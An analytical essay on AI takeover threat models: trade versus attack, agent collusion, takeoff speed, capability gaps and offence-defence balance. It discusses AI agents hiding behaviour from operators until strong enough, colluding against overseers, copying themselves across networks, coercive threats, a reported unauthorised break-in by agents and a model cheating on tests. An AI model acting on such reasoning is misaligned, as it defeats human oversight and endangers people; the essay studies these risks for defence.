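Their proposal also requires people to have something worth buying. They argue that this could remain true even if AI became better than people at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do either 100 units of research or 50 repairs, while a person can do either 1 unit of research or 2 repairs. The AI gives up 2 units of research for each repair it does, while the person gives up only half a unit. If the AI gives the person 1 unit of research for each repair, both gain.

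However, this shows only that trading with people is better for the AI than ignoring them. The person's hour of work saves the AI at most 4 units of research. If the energy and land that support the person for that hour could instead run the AI for three minutes, the AI would produce 5 units, so it would do better to take those resources. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would stop protecting people if AI systems ran short of something people need to live, such as energy. They reply that a powerful AI might remove the shortage, for example by helping to build fusion reactors.

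They also accept that the rights would let AI systems gather resources for a later attack, so they would take the rights away from any system that used its wealth to become more dangerous. They think the rights would reduce the risk in most cases where the rights made any difference. Whether that holds for a world-state maximiser depends on how fast its chance of a successful attack grows. Suppose that trade raises the value of cooperating from 10% to 30% of the value of control, and that a failed attack is worth nothing. An agent with a 20% chance of success would attack without the rights but cooperate with them. If ten years of saving then raised its chance to 40%, it would attack.

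### An agent that fears its own successors

The economist Joshua Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, gave a different reason why an agent might hold back. In his model, a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one without losing anything itself. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips starts with no power. Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that to gain power it must create one whose goal is power.

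The paperclip AI could use such a power-seeker to collect resources, but decides not to create one because it would be stronger than the paperclip AI and have a different goal, so it would keep the resources for itself. The paperclip AI's own developers faced the same control problem when they created it.

This is a good argument about an agent that can't make its successors share its goals. It doesn't apply to an agent that can run more copies of itself or buy more computers. The agent may also be better at alignment than its developers were, as Agent-4 is in *AI 2027*. And one agent's restraint won't protect people if a careless company or another agent builds the power-seeking AI instead. Gans says his argument can't rule out an AI destroying humanity. At most, the argument suggests that some agents would want AI progress to slow down until they had solved the alignment problem for themselves.

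### Winning without a war

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano described two ways people could lose control of a world full of AI systems. In the first, AI improves people's ability to achieve what they can measure much more than their ability to achieve what they want. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce reported crime. The AI could do this by preventing crimes, but discouraging complaints or creating a false sense of security might be easier. As more institutions work like this, people lose the ability to notice what has gone wrong and correct it.

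In the second, training produces some systems that seek influence. They do their jobs well because this gains them more influence while people are in charge. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack causes some automated systems to fail. Their failures disrupt others, and people depend on the systems too much to restore order. The influence-seeking systems that behaved well to avoid correction then have no reason to keep doing so.

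A world-state maximiser would fit this second story well. A crisis could raise many agents' chances of success, so they might all act at once without communicating. People would then have no time to learn from the failures.

Christiano also gave a reason why people might keep most of their influence, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from games such as noughts and crosses, where the second player can't have a winning strategy because the first player could copy it. The assumption is that a group of people could match any strategy a misaligned AI with similar resources could use to gain lasting influence. So if misaligned agents start with 1% of the world's resources, and people with loyal AI systems hold the other 99%, people can invest, trade and defend themselves in the same ways and keep about 99%.

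Small violations of the assumption matter if they last. If the misaligned agents' resources grew by 10% a year relative to everyone else's, the agents would overtake people after about 48 years. Christiano listed several ways the assumption could fail. People might not be able to build AI systems that are both loyal and competitive. People need food and clean air, so biological warfare would hurt them more than it would hurt the agents. They are also vulnerable to persuasion, and may be less willing than an agent to take reckless risks.

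The first of these failures is also the main weakness in Buterin's argument. If every leading company has deployed misaligned agents, people legally own most of the resources, but the agents decide how to use them. The assumption is much more reassuring if only some companies have failed.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. Governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI can fill most of these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to care what people want. A government that got nearly all its revenue from AI companies might be less responsive to its citizens, as some oil-rich governments are, because it wouldn't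 depend on their work or taxes.

The losses could reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need workers could spend their profits on lobbying for looser rules, and AI systems could produce the news and entertainment that shape how people vote. A company or country that kept people in charge might fall behind its competitors. By the time most people wanted to reverse the change, they might be unable to force a reversal through strikes or military power.

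One objection is that people could ask loyal AI systems to warn them if they were losing control and help them organise to keep it. Kulveit and his colleagues' argument requires competition to be strong enough to defeat such efforts, which is hard to establish in advance. But the objection is much weaker if the AI advisers are misaligned, because their goals would favour people giving up control and they could offer plausible reasons for each step.

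Another objection is that people can be secure without being useful. Pensioners and children live well in many countries, though few of them work. But they are protected by people whose work and votes still matter, including their own relatives. If nobody's work was needed, people's security would depend on property rights and elections alone. Those could last a long time, but an agent that controlled the police and the courts' computer systems could end them.

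### Whether the agents would work together

Competing agents would be much less dangerous if people could play them off against each other. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, wants people to give many AI systems narrow tasks, such as designing equipment or looking for weaknesses in each other's plans. He thinks such systems could help people build strong defences before more dangerous AI arrives. The defenders could then keep most physical resources out of a later attacker's reach.

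In an online exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky objected that the systems would cooperate against their overseers. If twenty agents much smarter than people could all do better by working together, he thought it hubris to expect people to find an arrangement that stopped them. He argued that the agents could cooperate even if their goals differed, as long as they preferred dividing the world among themselves to leaving people in charge.

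Drexler replied that anyone who dismisses a promising approach for this reason should offer something like a theorem. He added that a system can perform a task at a superhuman level without being the kind of general agent Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody would produce a proof. He also accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked how people could use them to stop stronger ones that might appear six months later. Drexler pointed to the defences, so their disagreement again depends on how much time people would have.

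A simple calculation suggests that an agent would betray the others when the reward for doing so exceeds its expected share of a takeover. Suppose twenty agents plan a takeover with a 90% chance of success and will share the world's resources equally. Each can expect 4.5%, so an agent whose utility is linear in resources won't inform on the others for a reward of 1%. If the plan has only a 10% chance of success, each can expect 0.5%, and the agent will accept the same reward. Rewards therefore work best while the agents are still weak, provided that an agent believes people will give the reward they promised.

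A plot is also fragile if any member can expose it. If each of the twenty agents has an independent 5% chance of informing, the chance that at least one informs is about 64%. But copies of one model may not behave independently. Salib and Goldstein point out that millions of copies with identical goals might act as a single decision-maker, in which case they would all inform or all stay silent. The break-in at Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI agents shows that agents from one company can act together without permission, but it is much weaker evidence about agents from rival companies with conflicting goals.

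Barnett doubts that AI systems would naturally unite against all humans. Some might side with people against other AI systems, as countries with little in common have allied against a shared enemy. This seems quite plausible while people still have a lot to offer an ally. Such alliances would help people less later, when an agent on their side might expect to gain more by switching.

### Promises that people can't check

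Agents may also trust each other more easily than they trust people. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* raises the possibility that advanced AIs could make credible commitments that humans can't. For example, two agents might let a simulated war settle their dispute if each could verify that the other was bound to accept the result. Such commitments would solve the problem that shifting power creates in the bargaining model, but only for parties able to verify them.

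Some people hope that a very rational agent would share with humanity anyway. They appeal to logical decision theories. An agent following one takes into account that others may have predicted its choice and acted on the prediction. Two such agents can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even if they play it only once, because each knows that the other will cooperate only with an agent that does the same. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares argues that this reasoning gives the agent no reason to be generous to people.

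Soares imagines someone who has locked a paperclip-maximising AI in a box and will release it in return for half the universe. The person doesn't really understand the AI, but thinks there is a 50% chance it will keep its promise. That gives them a quarter of the universe on average, so they open the box. Soares points out that they would have released a treacherous AI for the same reason. The AI therefore loses nothing by breaking the promise, and gets twice as many paperclips.

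The AI would have reason to keep its promise only if the person's decision depended on what the AI will actually do later. The person would need to understand its mind well enough to tell an honest AI from one that is good at seeming honest. They would also have to specify what they wanted done with their half. Another AI might offer its help for a smaller share. Soares thinks anyone who could meet these requirements could probably build an AI that was on their side, and would not need to bargain with a hostile one. He also thinks the AI would in practice hack or manipulate its way out.

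His argument is convincing for a single promise that an agent has to keep only after people have lost the power to punish it. It is less relevant to the small contracts that Salib and Goldstein propose, because a court can punish each breach before the next deal. But those contracts protect people only while the courts have power over the agents. Trade could make the years before the courts lose that power safer, and people could use the time to learn how to check what an agent will do. Trade can't by itself give a world-state maximiser a reason to keep its contracts once it no longer needs anything from people.

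## How large the capability gap will be, and how large it must be

How long courts, armies and regulators keep power over AI agents depends on how far ahead the agents get and whom they are ahead of. In a contest, the gap that matters is between the best AI and people using the next-best AI. The gap between the best AI and people working without any AI is already enormous in some fields and will probably keep growing, but people won't have to work without AI.

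These two gaps can be very different sizes. A chess program on a phone can beat the world champion, so an unaided player has essentially no chance against the best program, but a player who can consult the second-best program has a very good chance of a draw. Organisers of tournaments between top programs start the games from unbalanced positions because nearly all the games would otherwise be draws.

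As Kokotajlo objected to Buterin, the next-best AI helps only if people can trust it. If one company's agents are hostile and a rival four months behind has trustworthy ones, the gap is four months of progress. If every leading company has deployed misaligned agents, people must rely on older or weaker systems they still trust, and the gap could be several years. The difference in capability across either gap depends on the speed of takeoff, which is AI's progress from roughly human level to far beyond it.

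### Smooth progress or a sudden jump

In 2018 Christiano proposed a test for telling a slow takeoff from a fast one. In a slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be much faster than normal economic growth. Christiano expected a slow takeoff but gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

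He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which would give its owners almost as much economic growth and military power. The incredibly capable AI would then arrive in a world that its predecessors had already transformed, and no single developer would have a decisive strategic advantage.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later discussed this argument in detail. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. He accepted that every powerful AI would have a slightly worse predecessor, but denied that the predecessor must have nearly as much effect. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world.

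Christiano replied that the usefulness of AI should improve more smoothly than the chimpanzee example suggests, because developers try to make their systems useful, whereas evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. Yudkowsky thought this explained away the only good example without replacing it. Fairly few genetic changes separate humans from a chimpanzee-like ancestor, which suggests to him that some small changes in design bring very large gains in general ability.

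Another of his examples is about takeover. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has a strong reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it. Once it can hide everything, it has a reason to act, so its behaviour changes all at once even if its ability to hide improved steadily.

This is a good argument against relying on early misbehaviour as a warning, but a weaker one about the capability gap, because the defenders' AI could have improved just as steadily in the meantime. Christiano's slightly worse AI would still exist, and might be good enough to spot what the operators could not.

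Yudkowsky's reason for expecting slow economic growth is more worrying. He pointed out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval takes most of the time. If he is right, defenders could have an AI nearly as good as the attacker's but have hardly begun to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, but they find that mostly reassuring.

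### When AI research speeds itself up

Yudkowsky expects recursive self-improvement, which would accelerate progress only if AI gets better at research more quickly than the research gets harder.

In 2025 Davidson and Daniel Eth modelled the case where AI does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed. In their model, growth accelerates if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles software efficiency, which is how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing power.

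To see why, let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r = 2, the next doubling of efficiency takes about 1.4 times as much research as the last one. But the AI is now twice as efficient, so it does research twice as fast, and the next doubling takes only 0.7 times as long. If r = 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much research, which takes twice as long even at the doubled speed. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

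| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for six doublings (64 times the efficiency) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 31.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 1.5 years |

With r = 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that the model predicts infinite efficiency after about 20 months. That is impossible, so the returns must fall at some point, but the model doesn't determine whether they would fall before or after the AI became far too capable for people to resist.

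Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a more general version that allows people to do some of the research. They call growth a self-sustaining acceleration if AI progress would keep speeding up without any more human researchers or chips. It depends on elasticities, which measure how much one thing changes, in per cent, when another rises by 1%. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, Ȧ the rate at which it improves, and C the capability of AI systems. The condition is

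ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The first term covers how past progress directly affects the difficulty of further progress. The product covers the feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI speeds up research. As an invented example, suppose the first term is 0.5, 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.8%, and 1% more efficiency raises capability by 0.5%. The total is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, so progress slows down unless people keep adding resources. If AI becomes more useful to researchers, so that 0.8 rises to 1.2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates even without added resources.

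In most industries that economists have studied, the first term alone is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. But AI algorithms have improved quickly. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on a basic test fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year. Developers also added many more people and chips over those years, so this doesn't show that AI progress can sustain itself.

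They also tried to estimate how close the real world is to the threshold, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles by combining many tests into one scale. They estimate that acceleration can sustain itself only if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the figure has been around 9% since coding agents arrived, and it seems to be rising.

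The difference between 9% and 15% a point compounds. At 15 points a year, roughly the pace since 2024, a 9% gain per point would make research about 3.6 times as productive after a year, and a 15% gain would make it about 8 times as productive. The estimate is rough, as its authors say. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

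Several things could stop a runaway acceleration in AI progress. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and AI may help with coding much more than with deciding what to try. Extra copies of an AI may also repeat a lot of each other's work. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes this case and predicts progress closer to linear than exponential. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are less confident that bottlenecks would hold, because a richer economy can pay for more research. In one of their simulations, fully automating software research and just 5% of research elsewhere leads to unlimited growth within six years.

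People might not notice when AI crosses the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold using a number like the reproduction number of a disease, which is above 1 when each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. The number could pass 1 before progress looked any faster, and progress could be very fast while the number was still below 1. In the table, for example, the second doubling takes about five months and ten days instead of six months when r = 1.2, and existing tests couldn't reliably measure that difference.

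### What the measurements show

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI can complete 50% of the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

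Going from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 35 months means doubling every 4.7 months. But METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could be anywhere from 3.5 to 5.6 months. Lee doubts that anyone can tell from these results whether progress sped up in early 2026.

Later results were even less clear. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the many tasks where the model cheated. METR didn't consider any of those numbers reliable, though it thought the model wasn't far ahead of the best existing ones.

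Other measures do show an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The most important new evidence comes from METR, which published an eleven-week study of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, on 5 November 2026. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

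METR was confident that Anthropic hadn't sped up its models' improvement by increasing its training compute faster than before. It estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. But people still directed the work, and AI couldn't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important stages of training.

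METR itself gives two good reasons to be careful with the main number, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR found no major bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next year, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study and wasn't confident.

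Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying that publishing what was driving the acceleration could give others a roadmap for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but removing the evidence means the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

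Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers are much higher. Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers, which came from informal polls, as very weak evidence. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish.

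Code output gives a firmer estimate. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, researchers at METR (2026) estimated how much this would raise research productivity. In one standard economic model, if coding made up half of a researcher's work, eight times as much code would make the researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. All their models gave a factor of more than 2, assuming the new code is as good as the old and no wordier.

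Zvi concludes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year from improving itself without people. The post also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Claude might be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. The extrapolations rest on a short period of very rapid change and assume that the last parts of research will be no harder to automate than the earlier parts.

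Some evidence points the other way. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, and each further 1% costs people about $2,500 of work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 achieved an improvement of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The older models made no real improvement. But people had already put a lot of clever work into the task, and newer models might do better.

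Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's records of how its staff use AI. The length of real research tasks that AI could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Naam attributes this to the messiness of real work, which automatically marked tests leave out.

Both sets of findings could be right. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with improving AI, from broad ones, which help with most other things. AI's progress on well-specified technical problems might double in speed while its progress at managing vague, year-long projects hardly speeds up. A takeover would probably need both kinds of ability. It might involve breaking into computers, which is a well-specified problem because each attempt either works or doesn't, and also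 keeping governments divided for a year, which is a vague one.

### What a lag is worth

Narayanan and Kapoor say the freely available models are only a few months behind the best ones. Suppose the lag is four months. If the best models improve by 15 index points a year, the followers are 5 points behind. If everyone improves four times as fast, the same four-month lag means a capability gap of 20 points.

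The followers may not speed up as much as the leader, because the leader can do research with its best model before releasing it. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic's acceleration came from models it hadn't released, the three most recent of which finished training between July and October 2026. The table compares followers who stay four months behind the leader with followers who start 5 points behind and keep improving at 15 points a year.

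| Leader's progress per year | Gap if the lag stays at four months | Gap after a year if followers don't speed up |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| 30 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| 60 points | 20 points | 50 points |

The middle row is close to what METR's estimate for Anthropic would imply. If the followers gained nothing from AI research assistants, they would be 16 months behind after a year, measured at their own speed. In the bottom row they would be 40 months behind.

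That is probably too pessimistic for companies close to the lead, since they are automating their own research too. They can hire the leader's staff and learn from its published work, and thieves can steal its models. The right-hand column is more realistic for defenders who depend on older models or have far fewer chips. Keeping the methods private may slow a reckless competitor, which is McCandlish's reason for secrecy, but it also slows a trustworthy one that people might need if the leader's agents turned out to be hostile.

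We still can't tell from a gap of 20 points who would win, because test scores don't translate into odds of winning a war, as Goldstein pointed out. If each point makes AI research 9% more productive, as Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate, 5 points would make it about 1.5 times as productive and 20 points about 5.6 times. It seems easy for defenders to offset a 1.5-fold research advantage with more people, money and chips, but a 5.6-fold advantage could be very hard to offset, particularly if it keeps growing.

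### Chess with missing pieces

Chess is one way to measure how much skill can make up for a worse starting position. In January 2016 the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and gave him extra material or extra moves at the start of each. Nakamura drew three and lost one. Newer programs can start without a knight and still beat many grandmasters in fast games.

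So a large advantage in skill can outweigh a substantial disadvantage in resources, but only up to a point. The result also depends on how much time people have. A grandmaster with an hour to think makes far fewer mistakes than one with three minutes, which suggests that a sudden attack would favour the agents more than a slow struggle would. The extra knight is also worth much more to a grandmaster than to a beginner, who will soon lose it. Similarly, humanity's factories and armies would help much less if people used them badly.

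But a chess match differs in important ways from a conflict with an AI agent. Both chess players can see the whole board and know they are playing, while a hostile agent would try to keep people from knowing there was a contest. A chess program can't gain extra pieces between moves, but an agent could gain resources by working for money. On the other hand, people could try to unplug the agent or ask another program for advice, neither of which Nakamura was allowed to do against Komodo.

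### Small armies and large empires

Kokotajlo cites the Spanish conquests in the Americas as precedents for a takeover by a small force. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, with 168 men. The Spaniards had better weapons, horses, and experience of earlier conquests. These modest advantages were enough, even though the Spaniards were no cleverer than the people they conquered.

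The conquests show that a few agents can defeat millions of people, and that they don't need to do most of the fighting themselves. Tens of thousands of Cortés's soldiers came from peoples such as the Tlaxcalans, who had their own reasons to want the Aztecs gone. An AI that offered one government a decisive advantage over another might find allies in a similar way.

However, the Spaniards were also lucky. Smallpox killed a huge number of Aztecs during the war, and the Incas had just fought a civil war. An agent might be able to release a disease on purpose, but that would add to the capability it needs.

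The famous conquests are famous partly because they worked. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland through Florida, with weapons and horses similar to those used in the famous conquests, and four of them survived. If we count only the expeditions that succeeded, we will think small armies usually win.

A developer builds an AI, can test copies of it in thousands of invented situations, and can cut off its power supply. The Aztecs had no comparable control over Cortés, who could also draw on ships and reinforcements from a society they couldn't reach. An AI agent that still runs on human power stations has no outside base of that kind.

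A simple military model described by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester in 1916 shows how quickly numbers can outweigh quality. If soldiers fight one against one, an army outnumbered ten to one needs soldiers ten times as good to have an even chance. If everyone can shoot at everyone, it needs soldiers a hundred times as good, because the larger army also concentrates its fire.

Suppose resources count towards strength as soldiers do in a battle. Agents that control 1% of the world's resources would need to use them 99 times as well as everyone else if strength grows in proportion to resources, and 9,801 times as well if it grows with their square. With 10%, they would need to be 9 or 81 times as good, and with 25%, only 3 or 9 times. The gap that agents need shrinks quickly as people hand resources over to them. Neither rule suits hacking, where one flaw can disable any number of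 computers that share it.

### Being good at everything at once

Some sceptics doubt that any single agent will have all the skills a takeover needs. It would have to excel at strategy, persuasion, hacking, engineering and running large organisations, among other things, while competing with specialists in each. A triathlon winner would lose a relay against a team of the world's best swimmer, cyclist and runner. AI systems could also be as uneven in their abilities as Bobby Fischer, a brilliant chess player who believed absurd conspiracy theories.

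If the skills were independent, an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being good enough at each of five skills would have one chance in a thousand trillion of being good enough at all of them. But the skills of general-purpose models tend to improve together. GPT-4, for example, was better than GPT-3 at nearly everything. Companies also want AI that can run a business, which requires most of the skills on the list. And an agent could use specialised programs for the parts it was bad at, just as the manager of a research laboratory relies on scientists who know more than the manager does.

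The objection is stronger if we compare agents with other AI systems instead of with people. Even if one agent is better than every human at all five skills, the defenders may have specialised AI systems that are better than it at each one. That seems plausible if the agent is only a few months ahead, but much less so if it is several years ahead, because a general model can eventually overtake older specialised systems.

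The sceptics have a stronger case about plans with many steps. Some problems are too complicated to solve exactly by calculation, and others depend on facts that nobody has collected. An agent trying to build a new kind of microscopic machine, as in Yudkowsky's example, would probably need many experiments to get it working. Thinking faster might reduce the number of experiments, but it wouldn't make them unnecessary.

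Suppose a plan has five steps and the agent has an 80% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of completing the plan is 33%. If its chance of getting each step right is 95%, its chance of completing the plan rises to 77%, and if it is 99%, to 95%. An agent that can try a long plan only once therefore has to be extremely reliable, not just very clever, to be confident of completing it.

If an agent with an 80% chance of succeeding at each step of a five-step plan can try each step twice without anyone noticing, its chance at each step rises to 96% and its chance of completing the plan is 82%. An agent with a 95% chance at each step but only one attempt has a 77% chance of completing the plan. The capability gap an agent needs therefore depends partly on whether it can fail without being noticed.

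## Whether attack or defence has the advantage

Two sides with equally good AI can still have very unequal chances of winning, because some things are much easier to attack than to defend. The offence–defence balance describes whether a given effort achieves more in attack or in defence. Writers on strategy have mostly treated this balance as a fixed feature of an era's weapons. In 1914, for example, machine guns and barbed wire made territory much harder to capture than European governments had expected.

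Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance between attack and defence also depends on how much effort the two sides make. If both increase their efforts equally, attackers may gain at first and defenders later. AI lets everyone do far more, so it could shift the balance even if attackers and defenders had identical systems.

### A hundred flaws

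Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of hacking concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's developers don't. Suppose a system has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders each find the same share of them, q, but they search independently, and the defenders fix every flaw they find at once. The attackers can use only the flaws that they have found and the defenders have missed. On average they hold

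100 × q × (1 − q).

If each side finds 10% of 100 flaws, the attackers find ten, but the defenders have already fixed one of those, which leaves nine. At 50% the attackers are left with 25, at 90% with nine, and at 99% with about one. Better tools therefore help the attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and after that they help the defenders.

When attackers and defenders each find very few of the flaws in a system, they rarely find the same ones, so the defenders' fixes remove almost none of the flaws the attackers find. The security researcher Eric Rescorla used this in 2005 to question whether looking for flaws is worth a defender's time. Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same result at low levels of effort. But the number of flaws is finite, so defenders who find nearly all of them leave very few for attackers.

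The two sides may also use similar tools, which would help the defenders. Suppose each side finds 50 flaws, but 25 of them are easy ones that both sides always find. The attackers then have about 17 usable flaws instead of 25.

The assumption that defenders immediately fix every flaw they know about is much less realistic. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, two months after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used. The table extends the model to defenders who have fixed only some of those known flaws when the attack comes.

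| Share of flaws each side finds | Attackers' usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | If they fix 90% | If they fix half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 17.1 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.8 | 50 |

In the last column, defenders never benefit from better tools. In this model, improving both sides' tools can eventually help defenders only if they fix more than half of the flaws they find. New flaws can also keep defenders from benefiting, and AI is now writing an enormous amount of new software. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence wins in the long run if defenders can find a large majority of their flaws faster than developers introduce new ones.

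An average of one usable flaw may also be too many. If each side has a 99% chance of finding each flaw, the attackers still have a 63% chance of finding at least one that the defenders missed. At 99.9%, that chance falls to about 10%. How much this matters depends on what a single flaw lets the attackers do.

Suppose now that the attackers have better AI than the defenders. If there are 100 flaws and the defenders find 99% of them, the attackers are left with about one even if they find every flaw, so their extra ability gains them almost nothing. This is the best reason to think that good defences could make up for a large capability gap. But it assumes that both sides are looking for the same 100 flaws. If a much more capable agent can also exploit 20 flaws of a kind that the defenders' tools can't recognise, it will have all 20 however thoroughly the defenders search. Yudkowsky's argument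 about unforeseeable plans amounts to the claim that there will always be flaws like these.

### One weak point

Invasions follow the same pattern as hacking in Garfinkel and Dafoe's other main model. For example, a front might have ten points, each with room for one division. Attackers have to outnumber defenders two to one at a point to break through. The defenders don't know where the attack will come, so they spread out evenly. If each side has one division, the attacker sends all of it to one point and gets 0.8 of a division through. With two divisions each, 1.2 get through. With five each, the defenders have half a division at every point and nothing gets through.

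In both models, defenders can hold any point they cover fully, and there are few enough points that they can eventually cover them all. If either condition fails, extra effort on both sides may keep helping the attacker indefinitely.

In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025), Otto Barten and Sammy Martin apply similar reasoning to takeover and recommend layered defence. Safety engineers often compare layered defence to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, because every slice has holes but few holes go all the way through the stack. If four layers each stop 80% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.16% of attacks get through all four.

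But an agent can choose where to attack. If one route to control passes through only one of the four layers, the agent will take it and succeed 20% of the time. Barten and Martin generalise this in their "single domain theorem", which says that the whole defence fails if attackers can win in one domain and winning there is enough for takeover.

The theorem is true almost by definition. The hard part is showing that at least one domain is sufficient. Buterin assumes that none is when he claims that strong defences in one area can offset weak ones in another. Buterin could be right, and so could Barten and Martin, depending on whether the agent only wants to kill people or wants to run the world afterwards.

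Barten and Martin's example of a sufficient domain is an AI that persuades someone to connect it to a weapon of mass destruction, uses the weapon once, and threatens to use it again unless people obey. Even this would take more than one kind of success, because governments would have to keep giving in while they searched for the computers running the AI. A world-state maximiser would also have trouble making the threat credible. If people refused, using the weapon again could destroy power stations and factories that the agent needs, and the agent places no value on keeping its word in itself. It would carry out the threat only if it expected this to frighten others into obeying, or if it had little left to lose.

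In another of their examples, a logistics AI passes its developers' safety tests and then quietly copies itself around a network. A separate security organisation notices odd traffic, other monitors detect excessive use of computing power, and people cut off the AI's servers in time. The defence works because the agent has to do many suspicious things before it is strong enough to win. The later layers would have nothing to detect if an agent could win in one quick step.

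Barten and Martin also argue that defenders have to obey the law. A security company can protect its customers' computers but generally can't break into the attacker's. Police can act only after someone has broken a law, and only in their own territory. An army that disables a data centre abroad may start a war. But a hostile agent can spend stolen money and spread to any computer it can get into.

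The law helps defenders too. They can raise money openly, hire people, and ask the authorities for help, while an agent that breaks the law has to hide. Governments can also change the rules quickly when they are frightened enough, as they did in the pandemic, so the law restricts defenders more before anyone recognises an emergency than after. The law might not protect against gradual displacement, because an agent that gained power through persuasion and legal business might never commit a crime.

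### Whether friendly AI could protect the world

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that even if some companies build powerful and loyal AI, in many scenarios it would fail to protect people from other companies' hostile AI. Attack may be easier than defence, the loyal AI may lack the resources it needs, and people may not trust it enough to let it act. In some cases it could protect them only by preventing anyone from building hostile AI.

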